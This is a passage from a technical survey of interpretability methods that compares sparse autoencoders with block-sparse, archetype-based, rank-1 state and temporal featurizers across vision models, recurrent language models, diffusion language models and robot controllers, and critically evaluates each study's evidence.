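Fel and colleagues looked for concepts that belong to a scene rather than to one object. They rendered 12 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around them, then ranked DINOv3 blocks by how closely each block's contribution followed the lighting. For all 12 models, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the shadow it cast.

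Because the sun's position is known, this is a good check that the blocks respond to something real. It is weaker evidence that lighting needs a block, because the norm alone tracked the brightness, and a single SAE latent can also vary in strength. Fel and colleagues write that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they didn't train one for this test.

They also trained a BSF on the activations that produce the image in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). One block corresponds to pretzels. They prompted the model for a pretzel and held the block at one point during four steps of image generation, then repeated this with other points taken from real activations. Each point produced a pretzel with a different twist or braid. For hats and cups of coffee, they fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of points in a block. Moving across the grid gradually changed the angle of a hat's brim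 or the pattern in the milk, although neither axis had a clear meaning of its own.

Unlike the DINOv3 results, these pictures show that positions within a block affect the output. Fel and colleagues argue that staying inside the region of real activations keeps the images natural, and that single SAE directions can't follow such a region. Both claims are plausible, but the steering experiments include neither a measure of image quality nor a comparison with an SAE.

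In follow-up work, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) changes the method by using the objects in images to guide the training of blocks. It treats objects only as stand-ins for concepts, because a concept can also be a property that different objects share, such as lighting. Another follow-up, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), compares blocks with single directions in robot controllers.

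Fel and colleagues write in *Structuring Sparsity* that block sparsity "is unlikely to be the right prior everywhere". They expect it to fit language and video poorly if applied without changes, since concepts there may be hierarchical or unfold over time.

### Mixtures of landmarks as a rival picture

A block is a flat subspace that extends without limit in every direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that visual concepts are bounded regions instead. On this account, which its researchers call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, a network has a large set of landmark points, or archetypes, divided into groups called tiles. One tile might contain animals and another positions in the image. An activation is a sum over a few active tiles, and each active tile contributes a weighted average of its archetypes:

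x = Σ (α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …), with every α at least 0 and the α's in each tile adding up to 1

A patch could be mostly rabbit with a little hare in the animal tile, and halfway between left and right in the position tile. Each tile's possible contributions fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape with archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum.

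The two accounts overlap, since in both an activation is a sum of contributions from a few low-dimensional sets, and a small enough tile fits inside a block. They differ most clearly on steering. If concepts are directions, one can keep strengthening a concept, but if they are archetypes, the effect should peak when the activation reaches the archetype. Pushing further should then move the activation away from anything the network normally represents. The paper suggests this is one reason SAE steering often stops working at high strengths.

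Part of the motivation for using blocks of directions comes from the 32,000-atom SAE. Its atoms overlapped more than random directions would, some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions (such as those for white shirts and black shirts), and three latents that encode position were active across the whole dataset. These findings fit poorly with the idea that features are sparse and nearly perpendicular. But this SAE forces every atom to be an average of real activations, which could itself make the atoms more alike.

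The theoretical argument is based on attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and the layer sums the heads' outputs. This matches the equation, with one tile per head. However, attention alone doesn't establish the hypothesis, which requires a fixed set of archetypes, because the vectors being averaged change with every image. DINOv2's training may provide the fixed archetypes, because it compares images with a fixed set of 128,000 learned prototypes. If this explanation is right, the geometry depends on architecture and training, and there is less reason to expect it in a network without attention, such as InceptionV1.

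Fel, Wang and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. In one test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the image's tokens with less error than the SAE did. But the archetypes were fitted separately to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images, and the tokens of a single image vary in few dimensions anyway.

In another test, straight lines between tokens quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths that stepped from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to it. This fits the hypothesis less neatly than it seems to. A sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Two tokens that use the same tiles should therefore have a straight path between them inside the region the hypothesis allows. The result is compatible with the hypothesis if tokens often use different tiles, or if real activations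 fill only part of that region.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations may not be enough to identify the tiles. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, and also of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from three concepts with two archetypes each or from two concepts with three each. Without further assumptions, training a dictionary on that layer alone would not be enough to determine which. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers, which would limit the method to models that have attention.

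## Recurrent and state-space models: when the memory is a matrix

A transformer stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Recurrent models, including state-space models, compress the earlier text into a recurrent state of fixed size, which they update at every token. In most recent designs, this state is a set of matrices. The activations that pass between layers are still vectors, so researchers could apply an SAE to either the vectors or the matrices.

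### How each token updates the memory

Each recurrent layer has several heads, and each head has its own state S. At token t, the head computes a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ, all of them lists of numbers. In the simplest rule, called linear attention, the head adds the outer product of the value and the key to its state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The outer product vkᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. The head reads its memory by computing Sₜqₜ. Since (vkᵀ)q equals (k·q)v, a query retrieves each value in proportion to how well it matches that value's key.

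*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out that a state can hold only as many mutually orthogonal keys as a key has dimensions. In longer texts, the stored values interfere with each other, much as overlapping features do in superposition. The newer update rules differ mainly in how they remove old values to make room for new ones.

Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, shrinks the whole state by a forget gate αₜ between 0 and 1:

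Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

DeltaNet removes only what the state holds under the current key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and βₜ is the write strength. Rearranging gives Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ, so the update adds a single outer product of a correction to the stored value and the key. Yang and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet combines the two rules by multiplying the first term of DeltaNet's original update, Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ), by αₜ.

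Suppose a state holds the value (3, 2) under the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 5) under the key (0, 1), and the next token has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 4). With β = 1, DeltaNet replaces (3, 2) with (1, 4) and leaves (5, 5) unchanged. With α = 0.5, Mamba-2 halves both stored values and adds the new value to the first, which leaves (2.5, 5) under the first key and (2.5, 2.5) under the second. The difference affects retrieval in practice. When Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on retrieving a passkey from a text of about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet succeeded 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%.

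*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RWKV-7, which has a 64 × 64 state in each head. Each channel of the key decays at its own rate. The model removes old content with one key and writes new content with another, so even without the decay, one token's change to the state can require two outer products.

### Ordinary SAEs on the residual stream

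The residual stream, the activation that each layer reads and adds to, has the same form in a recurrent model as in a transformer, so an ordinary SAE works on it without changes.

Other linear methods had already transferred fairly well to these models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) steered Mamba and RWKV by adding fixed directions to the residual stream, though for some behaviours the effects were smaller than in comparable transformers. Adding a direction to the recurrent state also worked, but steering both at once changed behaviour by less than the sum of the two effects.

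*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained ReLU SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of Mamba-130M and of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. For each Pythia latent, it searched all of Mamba's latents for the one whose activity correlated most closely over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.74. The same search averaged 0.76 in a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. The average was therefore only about 0.02 lower across architectures than across seeds. RWKV-4 gave slightly lower correlations than Mamba.

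This is the best evidence that ordinary SAEs transfer, though the comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many latents to choose from. The closest matches also tended to be simple latents that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, while latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both sets of SAEs had the same encoder design, so a concept that ReLU latents can't isolate in either network would not show up as a difference.

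*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) reports a much stronger result, that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's latents align with a latent in Pythia-70M. It measures the overlap between two latents as the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. It counts two latents as aligned if their overlap is above 0.35, a threshold chosen after looking at the data. The highest overlap for any latent was only 0.41, and two unrelated latents that are each active on half of all tokens would have an overlap of about 0.33. Without a baseline from randomly paired latents, the 99.98% figure is very little evidence that the two models' latents correspond.

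Ordinary SAEs are also practical on much larger models. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team used the same procedure to train TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 family, which are transformers, and the Qwen3.5 family, which combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. Almost all of these SAEs had a negligible share of dead latents, but this doesn't establish whether the latents describe both families equally well.

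An SAE on the residual stream decomposes what a layer outputs after reading its memory, which may differ from what the memory holds. Wang and colleagues found an example in how Mamba handles repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in a passage, the model tends to predict B when A appears again. A transformer does this with attention heads that find the earlier pair. Mamba does it mostly in the state of layer 17, where it stores the information about A and B one token after B, so a search for B in the state update made at B would miss it.

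### Why one write needs a key and a value

Suppose a head writes the value (3, 2) under the key (1, 0). The write is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (2, 0). A query of (1, 0) retrieves (3, 2), and a query of (0, 1) retrieves (0, 0).

An SAE trained on two-dimensional activations might learn the atom (3, 2). This vector could describe what the head retrieves, but it can't replace the write to the state, because a write also needs a key to specify which queries should retrieve the vector.

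One way around this is to flatten each state into a list of four numbers and train an ordinary SAE on the lists. Its atoms can be folded back into matrices, but nothing makes those matrices resemble single writes. For example, the atom (3, 0, 0, 2) folds into a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), which returns (3, 0) for the first key and (0, 2) for the second. This matrix combines two writes, because a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is a single outer product only if ad = bc, and here ad is 6 and bc is 0.

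### Replacing a write with a learned atom

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts every dictionary atom to a rank-1 matrix, the outer product vᵢwᵢᵀ, in which wᵢ acts as the key and vᵢ as the value. For a 128 × 128 state, each atom has 128 + 128 = 256 parameters, compared with 16,384 for an atom of an SAE trained on the flattened state.

The rest of the method is close to a standard TopK SAE. Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens through Qwen3.5-0.8B and recorded the states of its Gated DeltaNet heads. Each head has its own dictionary of 2,048 atoms and uses 32 of them to reconstruct each state. An extra loss term to revive inactive atoms had limited success, since only 316 atoms in the main head were active on held-out text.

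Compared with using flattened atoms, restricting atoms to rank 1 raised reconstruction error by 8% at layer 1, 4% at layer 9 and 75% at layer 17.

Young tests whether an atom corresponds to something the model writes, since good reconstruction of a state doesn't show this. At a given token, Young takes the atom with the largest latent, removes the model's own write βₜvₜkₜᵀ from the state, and adds the atom in its place, scaled by its latent. The model then continues as usual. The score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement, which is zero if the predictions are identical. For comparison, Young also deletes the write without replacing it and, separately, replaces it with a random atom of the same strength.

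The learned atom disturbed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, drawn from one head in each of layers 1, 9 and 17. A random atom usually disturbed them more than deletion did, so the atom's direction matters. The learned atom also did better than deletion 89.3% of the time on average across the 15 usable heads of layer 9, and at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2-370M.

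These percentages show how often the atom did better than deletion, but not by how much. At layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with deletion, a large improvement. At layer 1 it was 2.07 against 2.82, and at layer 17 it was 1.82 against 2.58. The atoms are still only partial substitutes for the model's writes. Even at layer 9, replacing a write with an atom typically changed the model's most likely next token at about 40% of positions, while deletion changed it at 63–70%.

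The evidence that atoms need the right shape is weaker than the evidence that they can replace writes. Young also trained an SAE on flattened states, then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into outer products, to take the largest outer product in each reconstruction. On Gated DeltaNet this worked 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. Young attributes the similar results to a single outer product already dominating these states, so that both methods find the same one.

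Surprisingly, WriteSAE had a clear advantage only on Mamba-2, by 82.9% to 76.3% in a version of the test that rescaled each replacement to the size of the model's write. Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal and so gives WriteSAE's atoms a different form for that model, but Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both write it as an outer product, like DeltaNet's. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) likewise uses "diagonal" to describe how Mamba-2's state carries over from one token to the next. If the write is an outer product, differences in its rank can't explain why WriteSAE's atoms resemble Mamba-2's writes less than they resemble Gated DeltaNet's.

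### Where replacement fails

Young reports several failures. For each network, the table shows the median cosine similarity between the better-aligned atoms and the model's own writes, and how often the learned atom beat deletion, where chance is 50%.

| Network | Cosine with the model's writes | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 0.152 | 48% |
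| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |

The failure at 4B matters most for anyone hoping to use the method on large models. Trained with the same recipe as the 0.8B model's SAE, the 4B SAE had a lower reconstruction error, but its atoms were no better than deletion. Alignment was even weaker in Qwen3.5-27B, at 0.085. Young concludes that reconstructing the state and matching the write become separate goals as models grow, and suggests training on the writes directly.

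DeltaNet's few aligned atoms match the writes almost perfectly but still fail as replacements. This version has no forget gate, so its state accumulates everything the model has written. The atoms match the average direction of all those writes, which can differ from the write at a particular token. Across the five networks, resemblance to the writes poorly predicts whether replacement works. Within Qwen3.5-0.8B, too, atoms that resembled no particular write did almost as well as atoms that resembled one (89.0% against 91.4%).

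Allowing atoms to be sums of two outer products brought no practical benefit in Gated DeltaNet. When Young made replacements in all 16 heads of layer 9, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.82% with these rank-2 atoms and 0.76% with rank-1 atoms. This is expected if each write is a single outer product.

Individual atoms also depend on the training run, which is a problem for ordinary SAEs too. Young trained WriteSAE from several random seeds and found that fewer than 1% of atoms had a close counterpart in another run, although the number of aligned atoms was similar each time. For example, one atom in the main run responds to delimiters next to numbers in lists, but another run may have no such atom.

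### Predicting the effect of a write

If an atom is a real unit of memory, its effect on the output should be predictable. Young derives a formula for how adding a small multiple of an atom to a Gated DeltaNet state changes the logit of a later token, meaning the score that the model converts into a probability:

change in logit ≈ G · (wᵢ·q) · (vᵢ·u)

G is the product of the forget gates since the write, so with a gate of 0.9 it falls to about 0.35 after ten tokens. The second factor measures how well the later query q matches the atom's key, and the third measures how well the atom's value matches u, the vector the model uses to score the token. The formula leaves out DeltaNet's erasure step, which is reasonable when later keys overlap little with wᵢ.

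The median R² between predicted and measured changes was 0.98 in the main head. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted G by least squares for each combination of prompt, atom and token, which makes a high R² much easier to achieve. R² was also high only for the tokens whose logits moved most, and fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, it was slightly negative.

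A harder test was to choose a token, use the formula to work out which write should promote it, and measure the change in the token's logit. Over 2,000 trials the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and measured sizes of the change had a correlation of only 0.16.

Stronger writes can still steer the model. Young wrote such a direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of the model's own writes. Tokens the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. Tokens ranked much lower never appeared, and the same edit had no effect in Mamba-2. Editing the state can therefore control a model's output, but the result is little evidence about the dictionary, because the directions came from the model's own output weights and not from learned atoms.

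A dictionary whose atoms match the write rule also has to be redesigned whenever that rule changes, and new architectures keep changing it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, and *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) adds a second state that accumulates the history of the first. The update to that second state at one token could reflect many earlier writes, in which case a rank-1 atom would no longer match it.

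### When position is a matter of scale

WriteSAE adapts SAEs from vectors to matrices, but it still describes a state as a sum of a few fixed atoms of varying strength. If the values that a model stores under one key moved around a circle, WriteSAE would have to spread them over several atoms, just as an ordinary SAE does. This problem comes from the geometry of the concept, so it can arise with vectors as well as matrices.

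*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest recurrent example. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design whose state is a single vector, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a scale, with later symbols at smaller scales. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to get to the next.

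For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The sequence A, B, A gives the state (1.01, 0.1). The first component is the largest, which identifies the first symbol as A. After outputting it, the network subtracts (1, 0) and is left with (0.01, 0.1), where the largest component is B's. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which identifies the last symbol as A.

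A flat boundary can easily pick out the first symbol, but not the third. Across all sequences, the first coordinate can be 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 or 1.11, and the third symbol is A at every second value. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so all eight states lie on a line. A ReLU latent can divide that line only once, so no such latent can represent "the third symbol is A". This is the middle-cluster problem from Hindupur and colleagues' argument, repeated at finer and finer scales.

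Csordás and colleagues investigated what the trained networks were doing by editing the state to try to change symbols in the stored sequence. In one method, they assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, and in another, that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. In the onion method, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, at a scale learned for that position. The table shows the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence in GRUs with different state sizes.

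| Assumption behind the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion edits worked. Linear probes could not read the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional state, and neither could nonlinear probes that tried to read every position at once. Probes succeeded only if they removed each symbol before reading the next. The networks probably use the onion solution because they lack space. Storing every combination of symbol and position as its own direction would take 270 directions in 64 dimensions, with up to nine active together, whereas the onion solution needs only 30.

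This is a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which every feature a network uses is a direction. It doesn't affect the weak version, which the larger GRUs support because they represented each position in its own subspace. Onion edits also worked on the larger networks, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses scale. The evidence that the small networks do also depends on the failure of the linear edits.

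The task suits this kind of storage unusually well. An onion can return its contents only in order, so it would be a poor general-purpose memory. Numerical precision also limits how many layers it can hold. Csordás and colleagues argue, without testing it, that large language models could face similar pressure because they also have many more features than dimensions.

Matrix states could in principle have both problems at once. If Mamba-2 wrote three values in a row under the same key with a forget gate of 0.1, a matching query would retrieve v₃ + 0.1v₂ + 0.01v₁, an onion representation in which the newest value has the largest weight. A dictionary of rank-1 atoms would match the shape of each write, but its latents would have the same trouble separating the older values. Whether trained state-space models store anything this way is an open question.

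## Diffusion language models, robot controllers and biological models

A recurrent model's state and a transformer's activations both depend on token order, but a standard SAE ignores that order because its training treats every activation as a separate sample. Shuffling the activations would leave the total loss of a ReLU or TopK SAE unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that this is another mismatch between SAEs and the networks they describe. Time also matters in diffusion language models, which revise the same text over many steps, and in robot controllers, which act in a scene that changes as the robot moves.

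### What SAEs assume about time

The argument begins by treating the SAE loss as a statement about probability. Minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to looking for the most probable codes, with the penalty expressing which codes seemed likely before seeing the activations. The loss adds up the penalties token by token, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

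P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T))

A product like this means that the codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. So a latent for French text that is active at one token should be no more likely than usual to be active at the next. The average number of active latents should also be the same at token 10 as at token 500.

Activations in language models violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension at each position in two models and found that it rose steadily along the text. When they reconstructed each activation as a combination of earlier ones, 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variance. By chance, 500 random directions would capture about 22% in a space with 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

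Rising dimension is a problem for an SAE with a fixed number of active latents. Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations vary locally in at least as many ways as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of latents even for nearby points.

The independence assumption only means that training does not reward codes for persisting across tokens. An SAE that reconstructs French text well will probably still use its French latent on token after token. How much slow-changing information SAEs lose therefore has to be measured.

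### Separating old information from new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts that share a dictionary D:

xₜ = Dz_p + Dz_n

An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and taking a weighted average of their codes. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code z_n from the remainder, xₜ − Dz_p. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

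Suppose the dictionary has three atoms at right angles and two earlier tokens have the codes (4, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 0). If attention weights them equally, the predictable code is (4, 1, 0). A current activation of (4, 1, 3) then leaves a novel code of (0, 0, 3), which has one active latent, while a standard SAE would need three. The current activation helps determine which earlier tokens are averaged, so the "predictable" code is not strictly predicted from earlier tokens alone.

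The method was trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B and reconstructed activations on web text as well as a BatchTopK SAE, with a normalised error of 0.139 for both. This result isn't a gain in efficiency, because the method's predictable code can have any number of active entries.

The codes contained different information. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part with equal energy, then scored how closely each part matched each code. A score of 1 means the part and the code have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

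| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs keep some slowly changing information but favour information that changes quickly. In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes, but their SAE codes were grouped by event much less.

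However, an average over earlier tokens changes slowly by construction, so any smoothing might produce some of these results. The main comparisons are with single-token SAE codes, so they don't show whether averaging ordinary SAE latents over neighbouring tokens would work as well.

The same doubt applies to a test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. When an unambiguous subject replaced the misleading one ("The sailors man the boat"), the similarity between the predictable codes for different phrases hardly changed, while the similarity between SAE codes changed a lot. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct grammar. But a smoothed code would also change less when a word is replaced.

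Another test placed words such as "apple" and "car" on a small graph and gave the model a 500-step random walk between neighbouring words. The model's activations came to reflect the graph's layout, and only the predictable code recovered that layout clearly. Averaging could also produce this result, because neighbours on the graph occur close together in the walk. More convincingly, replacing the current word's representation in the predictable code with another word's changed the model's predictions as the graph implies for four of the nine words. No other code allowed such edits.

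The method's results also depend on the layer. In a Llama model, the predictable part dominated the reconstruction in the middle layers but not at a layer about 81% of the way through the model. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next token. If so, the assumptions behind standard SAEs may be right for those layers.

### Diffusion language models

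A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked positions. At each denoising step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps some of them and masks the rest again. Attention runs in both directions, so a position's activation can keep changing after its token is fixed. (Image diffusion models also work in repeated steps, but they remove noise from pictures.)

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents at six layers of two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. It used separate dictionaries for masked and visible positions. This makes sense because both the token and its context are available at a visible position, but only the context is available at a masked one. Automated tests found interpretable latents.

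Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse. In the early layers of both diffusion models, it sometimes improved them, particularly when few latents were active. Wang and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but it also means that the SAE changed the computation. The SAE may have removed noise that interferes with prediction, in which case a lower loss doesn't show that the dictionary describes the original activation faithfully.

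Steering often worked better in diffusion language models than in comparable autoregressive models, which write from left to right. The steering score adds the increase in the target concept to 0.3 times the improvement in fluency. At the deepest layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 using the dictionary for visible positions, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored −0.02. Qwen scored higher at layer 14, halfway through the network. In Dream, the researchers added the steering direction at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, so the advantage may come from repeated intervention rather than better latents.

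Wang and colleagues compared the sets of most active latents at each position from one step to the next. They gave Dream 800 maths problems and varied the order in which it filled in tokens. It solved 8% with a random order, and its latents changed little between steps. It solved 56% and 59% with two orders that filled in the most confident predictions first. Under these two orders, latents at masked positions changed quickly at first and soon settled, while those in deep layers kept changing after the token was fixed. Three orders are too few to establish that these changes help the model solve problems.

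A dictionary trained on the base model also worked on the instruction-tuned version at every layer tested except the deepest, so researchers don't need to train a new dictionary after every round of model training. Both dictionaries assign each latent one fixed direction and treat each step as a separate sample. A concept that develops over 30 steps could therefore pass through several unrelated latents, much as a curve in an ordinary language model's activations does.

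### What SAEs find in robot controllers

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Many are built on a transformer already trained on images and text. OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. In π0.5, a separate network called the action expert uses information from the vision-language backbone to output continuous movements.

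There is good evidence that directions in these models carry usable information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* describes directions in feedforward layers that correspond to properties such as speed, and uses them to steer simulated robots and a physical arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study how well flat boundaries separate features relevant to action.

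SAEs found some features of this kind, but Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that most latents matched particular training demonstrations. They classified latents by statistics such as how many episodes each appears in and how often it switches on. A general latent might switch on briefly at every grasp, while a memorised one might stay on throughout a few nearly identical episodes. Models fine-tuned on larger and more varied data had more general latents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies similar statistics to models that also represent imagined future observations, and adds a category for latents that switch on before the event they relate to.

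The networks themselves memorise, so memorised latents aren't necessarily a fault of the SAE. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. In simulation, the robot followed the original task's path 99.6% of the time. In 50 trials with a physical arm, they moved the target object 10–15 cm before inserting the recording, and the arm went to the old position every time.

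This makes latents harder to label. If the soup can is always in the same place during training, a latent that seems to represent the can might instead represent the place. Grant and colleagues point out that steering a single latent can't show which of the two it represents.

### Good reconstructions and failed tasks

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on individual tokens. They then measured how often simulated robots completed their tasks when acting on the reconstructed activations.

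| Layer reconstructed | Variance explained | Success with original activations | Success with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA failed completely with an SAE that left only 0.1% of the variance unexplained, while π0.5 was unharmed by errors about 40 times larger. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's discrete actions. A small error can move an action into the wrong bin out of 256, and the mistakes compound as the robot continues. Failed robots usually stopped moving and never started again because the scene then stayed the same.

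Results from Grant and colleagues support this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, still succeeded about 80% of the time with token-by-token reconstructions. But the SAEs also differed between models. Fewer than one in ten OpenVLA latents were ever active at layers 16 to 31, compared with nearly all of those in π0.5's backbone.

Jin and colleagues then looked for latents whose activity changes at events such as a grasp or release, and switched off one latent at a time. Removing one of the five highest-ranked latents at OpenVLA's layer 31 reduced success by 19 percentage points on average, while removing a random latent had no measurable effect. In π0.5's backbone, no ranking of latents produced a drop of more than 3 points, but in the model's action expert, removing a single highly ranked latent usually reduced success to nearly zero.

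Such a collapse shows that a latent matters, but not what it represents. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a latent selected for one task hurt other tasks almost as much, so many of these latents probably serve movement in general. Milder edits were more informative. Multiplying one action-expert latent by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl about 6 cm higher, and it still completed all 30 trials. That latent came from the random sample, so the ranking doesn't identify every useful latent.

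### Whether a trajectory needs its own featurizer

Fel and colleagues suggest that VLAs may need their own featurizer because their activations follow a trajectory over time. This is plausible, since a reaching movement passes smoothly through many positions. But the activations can be smooth for a different reason than in language models. A language model computes each activation from earlier tokens, whereas π0.5 processes each observation without memory of earlier ones, so its activations change gradually mainly because the scene does.

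Grant and colleagues tested one way to build time into an SAE, by adding a loss term that contrasts the codes of adjacent moments. The cosine similarity between adjacent codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997, so the codes became almost constant. In three of the five models the SAE still explained at least 97% of the variance, but task success fell in every model tested. The researchers conclude that the codes no longer indicated the phase of the task, such as whether the robot was approaching an object or holding it.

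This result is evidence against forcing codes to be smooth over time, but not against every featurizer that uses time. Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues developed for language models, has a separate code for sudden changes and might preserve the moment of a grasp. Applying it to robot controllers would require averaging over earlier observations instead of earlier tokens.

Averaging tokens from a single moment can also destroy information. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's 50 action tokens before applying the SAE, success fell to 3%, compared with 81% when the SAE processed each token separately. For X-VLA, another controller, averaging raised success from 51% to 80%. This difference depends partly on how the researchers return the SAE's reconstruction to the network. OpenVLA-OFT also failed with averaged tokens, but not when the researchers kept the part of each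 activation that the SAE had missed.

Block-sparse featurizers handle trajectories differently, because one block can represent a path through space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* compares three-atom blocks with SAEs trained in the same way on about 52 million token activations. One block in π0.5 tracked the position of the robot's hand through an episode, although the model receives joint angles rather than coordinates.

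To compare how well the two methods steer the model, the researchers edited it so that the robot reached for an object other than the one in its instructions. The table shows how many blocks or latents they had to change, and how much of the effect of replacing the whole activation these edits reproduced in new scenes.

| What they changed | Blocks needed | Effect reproduced | SAE latents needed | Effect reproduced |
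|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Where the object appears in the image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The target position | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

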